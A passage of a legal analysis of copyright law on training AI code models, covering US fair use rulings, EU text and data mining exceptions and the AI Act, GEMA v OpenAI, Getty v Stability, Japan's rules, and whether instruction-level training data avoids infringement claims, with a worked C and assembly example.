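| Nature | Fair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| Amount | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Market effect | Fair | Fair | Fair, on the evidence | Unfair |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

In all three AI cases, the side that won on the "nature of the work" factor lost overall. The AI companies' most obvious advantage with code is that it is functional, but these outcomes are a reason not to rely on that too much.

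### Criticism of the Ross ruling

Dave Hansen of the non-profit Authors Alliance objected in its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court "Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use". *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), filed by supporters of Ross, had argued that the merger doctrine prevents copyright in individual headnotes. Westlaw's editors have to state a legal point accurately, usually in the court's own language and preferably within 800 characters, so they have few ways to write it.

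This objection matters for code even though it is not about fair use. Like a headnote, a short function has to do an exact job in a small space. If courts protect headnotes, developers can argue for protecting many short functions too. Programmers would then face more infringement claims from one another and from code model companies.

The law professor Matthew Sag had criticised the earlier ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) for giving little explanation of why Ross differed from companies that had won cases over copying for internal use. The plagiarism checker Turnitin, for instance, was allowed to store students' essays to compare them with other essays. The usual answer is that a plagiarism checker does not compete with an essay, whereas Ross competed with Westlaw. That distinction is sound, but Ross competed with Westlaw's search service,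 and nobody used its product instead of reading the headnotes.

Copyright owners took the opposite view. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) was written for the Copyright Alliance, whose members would benefit from a broad reading of the decision. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026), published before the appeal was argued, pointed out that Ross used relatively uncreative summaries, known as headnotes, and competed more directly with the copyright owner than the companies in the generative AI cases do. Using uncreative material should have helped Ross, so its defeat is a bad sign for companies that train AI models. But Ross was hurt by competing directly with Westlaw, and most of those companies can distinguish their cases on that point.

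While the appeal was pending, Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to a statement by the US Justice Department, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The department was not a party to the case, and its views do not bind courts.

### Which rulings bind which courts

*Ross* binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Courts in California, where the Copilot case is pending, may follow it but do not have to. Since OpenAI and many other technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, a developer could try to sue them there, although the companies could ask the court to move the case.

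The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on AI training and fair use. *Bartz* ended in a settlement. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that in June 2026 the thirteen plaintiffs in *Kadrey* asked Judge Chhabria for permission to appeal, noting that judges had reached different answers. *Kadrey* does not appear to have reached the Ninth Circuit. At the end of July, Contreras still listed no interim appeal of the fair use ruling, and a month later ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) marked *Doe v. GitHub* as on appeal but not *Kadrey*. The plaintiffs could appeal in the ordinary way after the trial court finishes with their remaining claim.

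The next ruling may come in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing in October, the judge appeared open to the view that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Judge Stein also has to decide fair use in the combined OpenAI cases, where the last briefs were due on 6 November (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit*, 2026). Neither judge appears to have ruled yet.

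### The purpose of a code model

In California, a company that trains a general code model would probably win on the fair use factor that concerns the purpose of the use. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026), written before the Third Circuit ruling, described an emerging judicial consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. Varga, for example, wrote ring_buffer.c to store readings in a queue, whereas the trainer uses it to teach a model how C programs work.

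Varga's lawyer would describe the purpose more narrowly: people go to both her repository and Copilot for working code. On that view, the two purposes are as close as those of Westlaw and Ross. But Ross trained its tool to do the one job that Westlaw does, whereas a model that has learned from Varga's file can do other jobs, such as writing a tax calculator. The courts' focus on what the product does as a whole favours the company.

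A specialised product would be easier to challenge. Suppose a company sells a commercial database library that it also publishes under the GPL, and a rival trains a model on that library to write replacements for it. The rival would have a weak argument that the training was for general learning, and its competitive motive would be similar to Ross's.

A ruling that training is fair use would not cover copying by a coding agent. When an agent opens Varga's repository and copies her file into a user's project, it uses the file as a ring buffer, which is what she wrote it for. The agent's maker would have to rely on her licence and meet its terms.

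### The nature of code

The second fair use factor is the nature of the copyrighted work. Courts protect functional works less than novels, and published code less than unpublished code. In *Sega v. Accolade*, the Ninth Circuit relied heavily on the functional nature of software when it held that copying a game's code was fair use. This factor therefore favours the trainer, although less for comments, error messages and the overall design of a large program than for a single routine.

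It is uncertain how much weight the nature of the copied work carries. According to Ritti and Whitford's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (2026), the judges at the *Ross* argument spent much of their time on market substitution and transformative use, which bear on market effect and purpose rather than the nature of the work. The innovators had argued in their brief that nature deserved more weight. That argument is stronger for software than for headnotes, because programmers often have to copy a program to reach ideas that copyright doesn't protect. Judge Bibas distinguished the software cases on the ground that their copying was necessary for innovation.

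The necessity argument is weaker for open source code than for Sega's game cartridges. Accolade had to take the code apart to learn how it worked, because Sega published only object code. Varga published her source code with comments, so anyone can learn her ideas by reading it. A trainer has to argue instead that a model needs copies of a great many files because it cannot learn from a few.

### Copying whole repositories

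Google copied 0.4% of Sun's code, whereas companies that train models on code copy entire repositories. Copying that much can weigh against fair use, but courts have allowed companies to copy whole works when the purpose required it. Google scanned complete books for its search service, and Anthropic and Meta trained models on complete books. Judges have considered how much the company needed to copy and how much of the work it then made available to the public.

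The amount factor therefore depends partly on what the model gives users. Judge Bibas found that it favoured Ross because users never saw the headnotes. A code model company cannot say the same without qualification, since models sometimes reproduce long passages, and a few recent agents have reproduced most of a project. An effective output filter would improve the company's position, even though it would not change the copying done in training.

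A company may also have to show that it needed all the code it collected. Training on a project's full Git history adds many near-identical copies of each file. The company could say that the edits teach a model how programmers fix bugs, which is a reasonable purpose. It would find it harder to explain why it kept exact duplicates that its own engineers considered useless.

### Which harms to the market count

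Suppose Varga offers her library free under the GPL and sells a $2,000 licence to companies that do not want to follow the GPL's terms. In one year, 20 companies that would have bought a licence use a code model instead. Each lost sale costs her $2,000, but the law may not treat all 20 the same way.

| What the companies received from the model | Her loss | Does the loss count? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 received most of her library, nearly word for word | $20,000 | Yes, because a copy replaced her work |
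| 10 received a newly written library that does the same job | $20,000 | Yes on Judge Chhabria's theory, if she can prove it; no on Judge Alsup's |

Judge Chhabria's theory fits code less well than it fits novels. Copyright lets a programmer write a free replacement for someone else's library, as long as the programmer does not copy its expression. If a human rival may take all of Varga's customers this way, it is hard to see why the same competition should count against someone who trains a model on her code. Varga's best answer is that the human rival did not copy her files in order to compete. The Copyright Office accepted in its 2025 report that competition from a model's non-infringing output can count as market harm, but acknowledged that this was uncharted territory.

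Programmers who lose work to code models have an even weaker argument under this factor, because it concerns the market for the copyrighted work, while wages pay for future labour. The statute does not protect Varga's job, even though an employer who uses Copilot instead of hiring her may do her more harm than anyone who copies her ring buffer.

The market for licences to train AI is another possible market to consider. Judge Bibas counted it, but Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros disagreed with the two California rulings, noted that the Ninth Circuit has not decided the question, and allowed authors to obtain documents about licensing (order summarised in Duane Morris, 2025). In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted lost fees for photocopying journal articles because publishers already had a workable way to sell permission.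 The Copyright Alliance makes the same argument about AI in its brief, citing deals that news, music and publishing companies have signed.

Open source developers have fewer such deals to cite. GitHub's April 2026 terms are some evidence of a market, because GitHub asked users for permission to train and gives them hosting in return. But a court could infer from GitHub's earlier terms and the free licences that the market price of public code is zero.

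### Terms instead of a price

The market effect factor refers to the "value" of the work as well as its market. Developers who charge nothing for their code can therefore argue from the text that its value includes the benefits the Federal Circuit recognised in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, such as credit and shared improvements.

The circularity objection is weaker for open source code. Authors began asking for AI training fees only after companies had started training, but programmers have exchanged code for attribution for decades, and most of them meet the terms without negotiating. A developer can argue that she is asking AI companies for the same thing she asks of everyone else.

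The company's best answer is that Varga loses credit when a user receives her code without her name, not when a copy stays on the company's servers. She could therefore sue over each infringing output without asking a court to find the training unlawful. This answer is good if close copies are rare and she can detect them, but she is unlikely to detect copies that users keep in private projects.

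A developer who sued would also need evidence of market harm, which the *Kadrey* plaintiffs lacked. If she sells commercial licences, she can produce sales records. A volunteer could look for falls in downloads, bug reports and contributions after code models became popular, but she would have to separate the effect of training on her code from that of the models' general ability. A model trained on everyone's code except hers would probably still write a good ring buffer, and her project would lose many of the same users.

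## The law in Europe and other jurisdictions

The European Union has no general fair use defence. A company that copies protected code there needs the owner's permission unless one of a fixed list of exceptions applies. Since 2019, two of these have covered text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns and other information. A company training a model in the EU may therefore copy Varga's ring buffer without asking her, unless she has reserved the right. The main disputes are about how she must reserve it, and whether the exception still protects the company if its model can reproduce her file.

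One repository can fall under several countries' laws. *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*, by Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who directs developer policy at GitHub, explains how this happens. Copying only has to comply with the law of the country where it takes place, but anyone who puts a work online must comply with the law of every country where people can access it. On this view, a company that trains a model in California on a German developer's code must follow American law when it makes the training copies, but it may have to follow German law once it offers the model in Germany.

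### The two mining exceptions

Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightholders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including commercial ones, but rightholders can opt out by reserving their rights. Both articles require lawful access to the work. Almost all generative AI developers rely on Article 4, according to *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, an article by the law firm REVERA.

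The two articles also treat software differently. EU law protects programs under a separate software directive. Article 4 expressly covers the rights in that directive to copy and adapt a program, but Article 3 does not mention them. On a literal reading, then, the research exception in Article 3 doesn't cover programs, so a university that trains a model on Varga's file would have to rely on Article 4 and respect any reservation, just as a company would.

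A public repository gives lawful access whether or not it has a licence, so a company may mine an unlicensed project even though nobody may put that project's code into a product. But Reda points out that the exceptions permit only copying, not posting the works online. Someone who collects unlicensed files for an open dataset, as BigCode did for The Stack v2, can therefore rely on Article 4 to copy them but not to republish them. Reda proposes that developers of open models publish a detailed description of their data so that others can rebuild the dataset from the original sources.

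### What counts as a reservation

Under Article 4, a rightholder must reserve the right expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online. An explanatory passage in the directive, called a recital, mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions as possible means. No court appears to have decided whether anything in an ordinary open source repository meets this test.

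| Signal | Does it reserve the right? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MIT notice | Probably not | It gives permission to copy and does not mention mining |
| GPL notice | Probably not | It leaves private copying free and does not mention mining |
| A sentence in the LICENSE file that refuses mining | Possibly | It is express, but courts may not consider ordinary prose machine-readable |
| A robots.txt file | Often, for a website that the rightholder runs | GitHub controls the file for github.com, and the software that clones repositories doesn't consult it |
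| A repository setting | Probably, if the owner chose it and software can read it | It does not follow the code into a stranger's copy |

German courts have considered whether an objection written in ordinary prose can be machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had copied his work to build a dataset for AI training. REVERA reports that the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the research exception and did not decide whether the commercial exception applied. The court suggested that a plain-language objection might be machine-readable, since software can now interpret prose. In December 2025 the appeal court upheld the result, but found that Kneschke had not shown that software could act on such an objection in 2021, when LAION made its copies. A company that trains a code model today would have trouble arguing that software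 cannot act on a clear English objection in a LICENSE file, because its own model could interpret it.

In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that news publishers whose robots.txt files blocked only certain named AI crawlers had not reserved their rights against a company whose crawler was not on the list.

AI companies and advocates of open culture both want a standard for opt-outs. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, supports the opt-out system but argues that it needs clear criteria and standardised, machine-readable reservations. Creative Commons, a non-profit, objected in *Key Issues* (2026), written in October for a European Commission consultation, that there was still no agreed standard and that companies did not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. A registry would suit code better than a setting on one website,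 because it could identify copies of a file wherever they appeared.

Even a valid reservation may do less for open source developers than for newspapers. It removes the exception, so the trainer needs permission, but an open source licence already gives permission. If Varga reserves her rights and keeps the MIT licence, the company can rely on that licence but must then meet its notice condition. This strengthens her claim to credit but probably doesn't let her block the training. She would gain less under the GPL, which allows private copying without conditions, because a company could argue that it needed no exception to train on her code as long as it did not distribute the resulting model.

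If she makes no reservation, the licence's conditions matter little during training, because Article 4 gives the trainer another source of permission.

### Copies in the output

Article 4 permits copies "for the purposes of text and data mining". The exception does not cover the copy made when a model gives a user most of ring_buffer.c, because the user wants a working ring buffer, not an analysis of one. It also does not cover distributing programs, which the software directive lists as a separate right from copying and adapting them. Biga uses this distinction to defend generous mining rules, arguing that creators keep their rights over what a trained system generates. Biga is right about the law, but Varga can enforce those rights only if she discovers the copy.

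European authors also have a moral right to be named, which American programmers largely lack. As Parolini notes, the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors this right separately from their economic rights. In Germany, Varga could assert that right even if her employer controlled the commercial use of her code, and the mining exceptions do not limit it. But the EU has not harmonised moral rights, and the UK statute excludes computer programs from the right to be named.

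The EU's 2001 copyright directive also has a rule similar to section 1202(b). It forbids knowingly removing electronic rights information without authority, if the person has reason to know that this will help an infringement. The rule might cover a script that strips Varga's opening comment. But the software directive has no such rule, so it's uncertain whether the protection extends to programs. A claim over a model's output would also face the problem that defeated the Copilot plaintiffs' output theory, because the rule refers to "removal".

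### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including the large models behind coding assistants, to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must enable them to identify and respect reservations of rights under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. Those who release a model under a free and open source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

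A recital states that providers should comply with the copyright duty wherever they train their models, so that nobody gains an advantage by training in a country with weaker rules. It is uncertain how far this attempt to extend European standards to training in California succeeds, because recitals are not binding and copyright law normally applies only within its own territory.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign its copyright chapter promise to keep their crawlers from bypassing paywalls and to exclude known piracy sites. They also promise to obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable rights reservations, to take proportionate steps against infringing output, and to give rightholders a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic signed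 the Code, while Meta refused.

The promises about crawling apply when a company crawls the web or has somebody crawl it on its behalf, so a company that downloads an existing dataset of repositories can argue that it is not bound by them. The company must still have the policy that the Act requires. The promise about output is more useful to developers, because a filter like Copilot's is an obvious way to keep it.

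Individual developers will learn little from the public summaries. Under the Commission's template, providers are asked to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. Varga could learn from an entry for github.com that her file might be in the data, but not whether it was.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, ordering changes and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By early December 2026, no fine for breaching the copyright duties appears to have been reported. The Act gives authors no right to damages, so Varga would have to complain to the company or the Commission,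 or sue under copyright law.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

European courts have gone further than American ones in deciding whether a model's weights contain a copy. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. It argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and returned large parts of them word for word in response to simple prompts. OpenAI answered that its models store patterns learned from the whole training set, not particular texts.

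On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court found that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both in the model and in its answers. The text and data mining exception covered the copies OpenAI made to build its training data, but not the training itself. The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement and held it liable for damages. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), it dismissed a further claim about altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the wrong people.

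The court reasoned that mining extracts information about a work, whereas a model that can recite a lyric has copied the lyric itself. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that no copy physically exists in the model, and that the court treated the possibility of reconstructing a work as if it were a copy. He thinks this stretches the word "reproduction" and defeats the purpose of the exceptions. The first objection is weaker than the second, because EU law defines reproduction to include indirect copies "by any means and in any form", which leaves room for a copy spread across many weights. But if every model memorises something, an exception that doesn't cover memorisation gives developers little security.

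*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, by the law professor Lemley and the computer scientist Cooper, predicts that American courts will take a middle course and find a copy of a work in a model only if it is easy to extract. That approach would probably lead to the same result on the lyrics, because simple requests were enough to extract them.

The evidence on code would be mixed under this legal test. The Copilot plaintiffs had to type in much of their own code to get a match, so OpenAI could fairly say that extracting it was not straightforward. That objection would be much weaker for the agents that reproduced most of a project in Meta's 2026 test. By the Munich court's reasoning, the weights behind those agents contain copies of the projects, and the mining exception does not excuse those copies.

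A company would then need the licence. For MIT code, the weights could be a lawful copy if the notices came with them. For GPL code, a company that released the weights would face the dispute over whether copyleft extends to the model. An output filter would not fully solve the problem, because it blocks the copy in the output but leaves the one in the weights. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that providers cannot easily remove data from a trained model, but still required them to prevent further infringements. The firm suggests filters, licences or retraining for future versions.

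OpenAI decided to appeal, focusing on memorisation, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. No ruling on the appeal appears to have been reported yet.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result on a different model. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI over its image model, Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. It still claimed that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model there.

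Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, so model weights could in principle be one. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not, because they had never stored or reproduced Getty's images. Getty won only a narrow part of its trade mark claim, over versions of the model that had generated Getty's watermarks. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and no Court of Appeal decision appears to have been reported.

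The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The London judge decided the case on the basis that the weights held no images, whereas the Munich judges found that the weights held the lyrics. If Varga could show that a model returns her whole file from a short request, she could argue that *Getty* does not apply to that model. For files that a model cannot reproduce, *Getty* helps companies that train abroad and sell in Britain.

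A company that trains a commercial code model in Britain is in a weaker position, because the UK's text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, like the EU's, but it does not appear to have enacted one. The company therefore has to rely largely on the open source licences themselves, so their conditions matter more in Britain than in the US or the EU. It would have no obvious permission to train on unlicensed code.

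### The first case at the EU Court of Justice

The Munich court's reading of the mining exception may not last, because the EU Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary added a pool, with dimensions, that the article had not mentioned. The publisher relies on a special EU right for press publications and claims no copyright in the articles.

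The court heard the case in March 2026, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November. He recommended that they not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He nevertheless took the view that the mining exception generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional.

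If the judges adopt that view, companies could train on public code in the EU with much more confidence, unless rightsholders have reserved their rights. Such a ruling would undermine the Munich court's view that the exception does not extend to training. It would not necessarily protect a model that reproduces particular works, since Szpunar described a general rule.

His advice on chatbot answers matters more for coding agents. Gemini had fetched the article from the web to answer the user, much as an agent opens a repository. Szpunar thought this can infringe if the chatbot bypassed a technical barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Merely repeating the article's facts does not infringe. He would hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible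 and effective measures against it.

In Varga's case, the way a ring buffer works is equivalent to a news fact, and anyone may use it. An agent that copies her file into a user's project gives the user her expression, so the user has no need to visit her repository. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license articles they put online for free. An agent's maker has a better argument about open source code, because the licence gives express permission, but only on its terms. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the court, which is still deliberating.

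### Japan

Japan gives AI developers more freedom to train on copyrighted works than the EU does. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act permits any necessary use of a work if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the ideas or feelings it expresses, and lists data analysis as an example. The exception covers commercial companies and has no opt-out, but it does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

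Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs treats running a program as the way a person enjoys it. Copying ring_buffer.c to teach a model how C works would therefore normally qualify for the exception for uses not aimed at enjoyment. Guidance from 2024 excludes training that aims to make a model output the creative expression in its training data, so a company that trained a model to reproduce Varga's library could not rely on the exception. Ordinary copyright rules apply to the model's output.

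## Whether training on instruction-level data avoids these claims

The disputes so far concern models trained on source files. A company might hope to avoid them by training on instruction-level data, meaning single machine or compiler instructions, or short runs of them, kept apart from the program they came from. The argument is attractive because a run of six instructions contains no author's name or copyright notice, so nobody can complain that a notice has been removed. Nobody can rebuild the program from it. It shows only how a processor carries out a small task, and copyright does not protect methods. On this view, the claims in the Copilot case would not apply.

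No published work appears to argue specifically that training on instruction-level data avoids these claims. The closest is *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation Approach to Extracting Algorithmic Logic from Neural Networks* (2025), whose stated legal aim is to use "non-copyrightable design ideas and standard elements" without coming too close to any one source. Its method avoids copying headers, comments and idiosyncratic wording. But it works with design ideas, not machine instructions, and it still keeps GPL code out of redistributed material or isolates it with its licence text.

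Several papers on compilers and binary programs treat licences as a constraint, even though the argument that instruction-level data avoids these claims seems most likely to appear there. The ethics passage of *Learning C to x86 Translation* (2021), which describes a model that turns C functions into machine instructions, advises later researchers not to use GitHub repositories with restrictive licences. *Code Translation with Compiler Representations* (2022) used projects whose licences explicitly permit redistribution of parts. Two papers on decompilers, which turn a compiled program back into readable code, took similar precautions. *SK2Decompile* (2025) trained only on public benchmarks and permissively licensed code, and *Decompile-Bench* (2025) cited legal concerns and discarded many GitHub projects without permissive licences. These precautions don't show what the law requires, and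 most of these projects used whole functions rather than fragments.

### One function, from source code to opcode counts

Suppose Varga's ring_buffer.c also contains this function, which returns the oldest reading without removing it:

```c
/* An empty ring is not an error, just a slow morning. */
int rb_peek(struct ring *r)
{
    if (r->count == 0) {
        log_line("Nothing yet. Is the sensor awake?");
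        return 0;
    }
    return r->data[r->tail];
}
```

A trainer who wants instructions must first copy the source file by cloning the repository, then run a compiler on it. The compiler first translates the code into a compiler representation, an intermediate language between source code and machine code. Many compilers share one called LLVM IR. This step discards Varga's comment but keeps the function's name, the name `log_line`, her message about the sensor and usually the name of the source file. The field names `count` and `tail` become numbered positions. *ComPile* (Grossman, Paehler and colleagues, 2023) shows the same change in a C function that adds two numbers. The function keeps its name, `sum`, but its parameters `a` and `b` become `%0` and `%1`. In the paper's Rust version, the parameter names survive too.

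The compiler then produces assembly, the readable form of machine instructions. On an ordinary 64-bit PC, the result might be:

```
rb_peek:
    cmp     dword ptr [rdi+16], 0
    je      empty
    mov     rax, [rdi]
    movsxd  rdx, dword ptr [rdi+12]
    mov     eax, [rax+rdx*4]
    ret
empty:
    sub     rsp, 8
    lea     rdi, [rip+message]
    call    log_line
    xor     eax, eax
    add     rsp, 8
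    ret
```

The compiler stores the text of the message separately, under the label `message`. The number 16 stands for `count` and 12 for `tail`, because those fields begin 16 and 12 bytes from the start of the structure. All the steps are still there, so this is a complete translation of her function.

The trainer can now cut the assembly into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions without a branch. One block is the three lines from `mov rax` to `mov eax`, which fetch the address of the array, then the position of the oldest reading, then the reading itself. Any C program that reads an array in this way would compile to much the same three lines, so under the merger doctrine Varga could hardly claim copyright in them.

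Finally, the trainer can discard the order and count the opcodes, which are the names of the operations. The function has two `mov`, two `ret` and one each of eight others. Those twelve instructions could be arranged in

12! ÷ (2! × 2!) = 119,750,400

different orders, and the counts omit the memory addresses and registers as well. Nobody could recover `rb_peek` from them.

| Stage | Names and notices | Structure | Protectable expression | Full copy? |
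|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned repository | All | All | All | Yes |
| Compiler representation | Function names and usually the file name; no comment | Complete | The message, and the design of a larger program | Yes, as a translation |
| Assembly | Function names, unless somebody strips them | Complete | The same | Yes, as a translation |
| Basic block | Usually none | A few steps | Almost certainly none | No, but the trainer has already made the copies above |
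| Opcode counts | None | None | None | No, but the trainer has already made the copies above |

The argument is therefore sound about the last two rows. Its weakness is that the trainer has to pass through the first three.

### Anonymous data and copyright

Removing names is a good defence against a privacy claim. The EU's data protection law, for example, does not apply to anonymous information. The Copilot plaintiffs' claims under California's privacy statute and for negligence were no longer part of the case when it reached the Ninth Circuit.

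Copyright does not depend on whether a copy identifies its author. The US statute protects anonymous works for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. Varga would own her code even if she had never signed it. Changing the code's form also does little to avoid a claim, because copyright covers object code as well as source code, and in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* the training questions derived from headnotes still infringed.

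### Sega, Connectix and the copies made on the way

For much open source code, the licence allows the first copies, so a company that compiles GPL programs on its own machines and publishes nothing may not need fair use. But it needs fair use or another defence for repositories without a licence.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions offer the best support. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without taking a licence from Sega. Its engineers decompiled the code in three Sega game cartridges and compared the printouts to work out what a cartridge needed in order to run. They described these requirements in a manual without reproducing Sega's code, and Accolade's programmers then wrote their own games. The court held that copying at an intermediate stage can infringe even if the finished product contains nothing infringing. But it found Accolade's copying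 to be fair use, because the company had a legitimate reason to study the unprotected parts of the code and no other way to reach them.

*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) went a little further. Connectix made software that let people play PlayStation games on a Mac. To write it, its engineers copied Sony's BIOS, the basic software inside the console, ran it repeatedly to see how it behaved, and disassembled parts of it. The final product contained none of Sony's code. Sony objected that Connectix had made far more copies than it needed, but the court thought the number of copies mattered little if the method itself was necessary. The court also did not count Sony's likely loss of console sales to a legitimate competitor against fair use.

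These cases support a trainer who copies whole programs to learn something that copyright doesn't protect. They also show that the trainer still needs a defence, which the instruction-level argument was meant to make unnecessary. Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on what the trainer wants to learn.

Ithemal, a model that predicts how many clock cycles a processor needs to run a basic block, is a strong candidate for avoiding these claims. To train it, Mendis, Renda and colleagues (2019) compiled whole applications, including Firefox, OpenOffice and several versions of Python, then ran them and recorded the blocks that the processor executed. The model receives a block and returns a single number, so its output cannot reproduce any of these applications.

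The necessity argument fits this kind of training well. Varga's published source code does not show how fast a processor runs it, and the manufacturer's documentation can be misleading. For one pair of instructions that depend on each other, Intel's figures implied 50 cycles per hundred repetitions, but the processor took 83, as Ithemal predicted. A trainer could write artificial blocks instead of copying real ones, but they might not have the same mix of instructions as actual software.

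A model that learns to write programs is much harder to defend on this ground, because Varga's source code is already open to read. The model's trainer would have to rely on broader fair use arguments.

### The decompilation rules in Europe

The EU's software directive gives anyone entitled to use a program two relevant rights, and a contract cannot take either away.

The first is a right to observe, study and test how the program works while running it in a permitted way. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that copyright does not protect a program's functionality. World Programming had studied SAS's statistical software by using it, without seeing the source code, and had written a competing product that ran the same scripts.

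The second is a right to decompile, which is narrower than the rule in *Sega*. Decompilation must be indispensable for making an independently created program work with others, and the information must not already be readily available. The user may decompile only the necessary parts and may not use the results for any other purpose. In *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), the court separately allowed a lawful purchaser to decompile a program to correct errors.

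The decompilation rule would rarely help someone training a model in Europe, because training is not done to achieve interoperability or correct errors, and the source code of an open source program is already available. The text and data mining exception is more useful.

### Whether a short run can infringe

Copyright can protect a short run of instructions, but it is very unlikely to protect a functional run of about six, the average length of Ithemal's blocks. *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) concerned a printer cartridge program with 33 instructions in one version and 45 in another. The Sixth Circuit overturned an order protecting the program because the lower court had not properly considered how far efficiency and compatibility limited the programmers' choices. It added that a short program can still be creative.

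The dataset shows why it matters to separate being recognisable from being protected. Mendis and colleagues started with 4,237,712 blocks and had 1,416,473 left after removing repeats, so about two thirds were duplicates. That fits the claim that compiled programs share a common stock of short sequences. But the researchers also list the number of distinct blocks in each of the ten groups of programs they used, and those numbers add up to 1,474,244. At most

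1,474,244 − 1,416,473 = 57,771

blocks can therefore occur in more than one group, and at least 96% occur in only one. Somebody who suspected that a particular program was in the data could compile it with the same settings and look for its blocks.

Instruction-level data is less anonymous than it looks, but that doesn't give programmers a claim. Much of the difference between blocks comes from the registers and addresses the compiler assigns, which no programmer wrote. The filtering test from *Altai* would exclude nearly all the rest as unprotected by copyright.

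### Whether anyone can rebuild the program

Nobody can turn opcode counts back into a program, and the same is probably true of shuffled blocks. Short runs of instructions can sometimes be turned back into one if they overlap. A dataset with every run of five consecutive instructions from `rb_peek` contains eight runs, each sharing four instructions with the next, so anyone can chain them together and recover the whole function. Long programs repeat some sequences, which makes the chain ambiguous in places, but it would still yield long passages. A company that argues its data can't be turned back into programs should use runs that don't overlap, drop duplicates and discard their order.

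An argument based on short runs of instructions also requires the training data to consist of short runs. *Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2024) describes LLM Compiler, a code-optimising model trained on 185 billion tokens of compiler representation in 10.7 million items, or about 17,000 tokens each. Ithemal's blocks average about 48 tokens. The two projects count tokens differently, but that can't explain a gap of more than 300 times. LLM Compiler also started from Code Llama, an earlier Meta model trained on source code, and the new data was derived from the same public code, so Meta can't claim that the model was never trained on source files.

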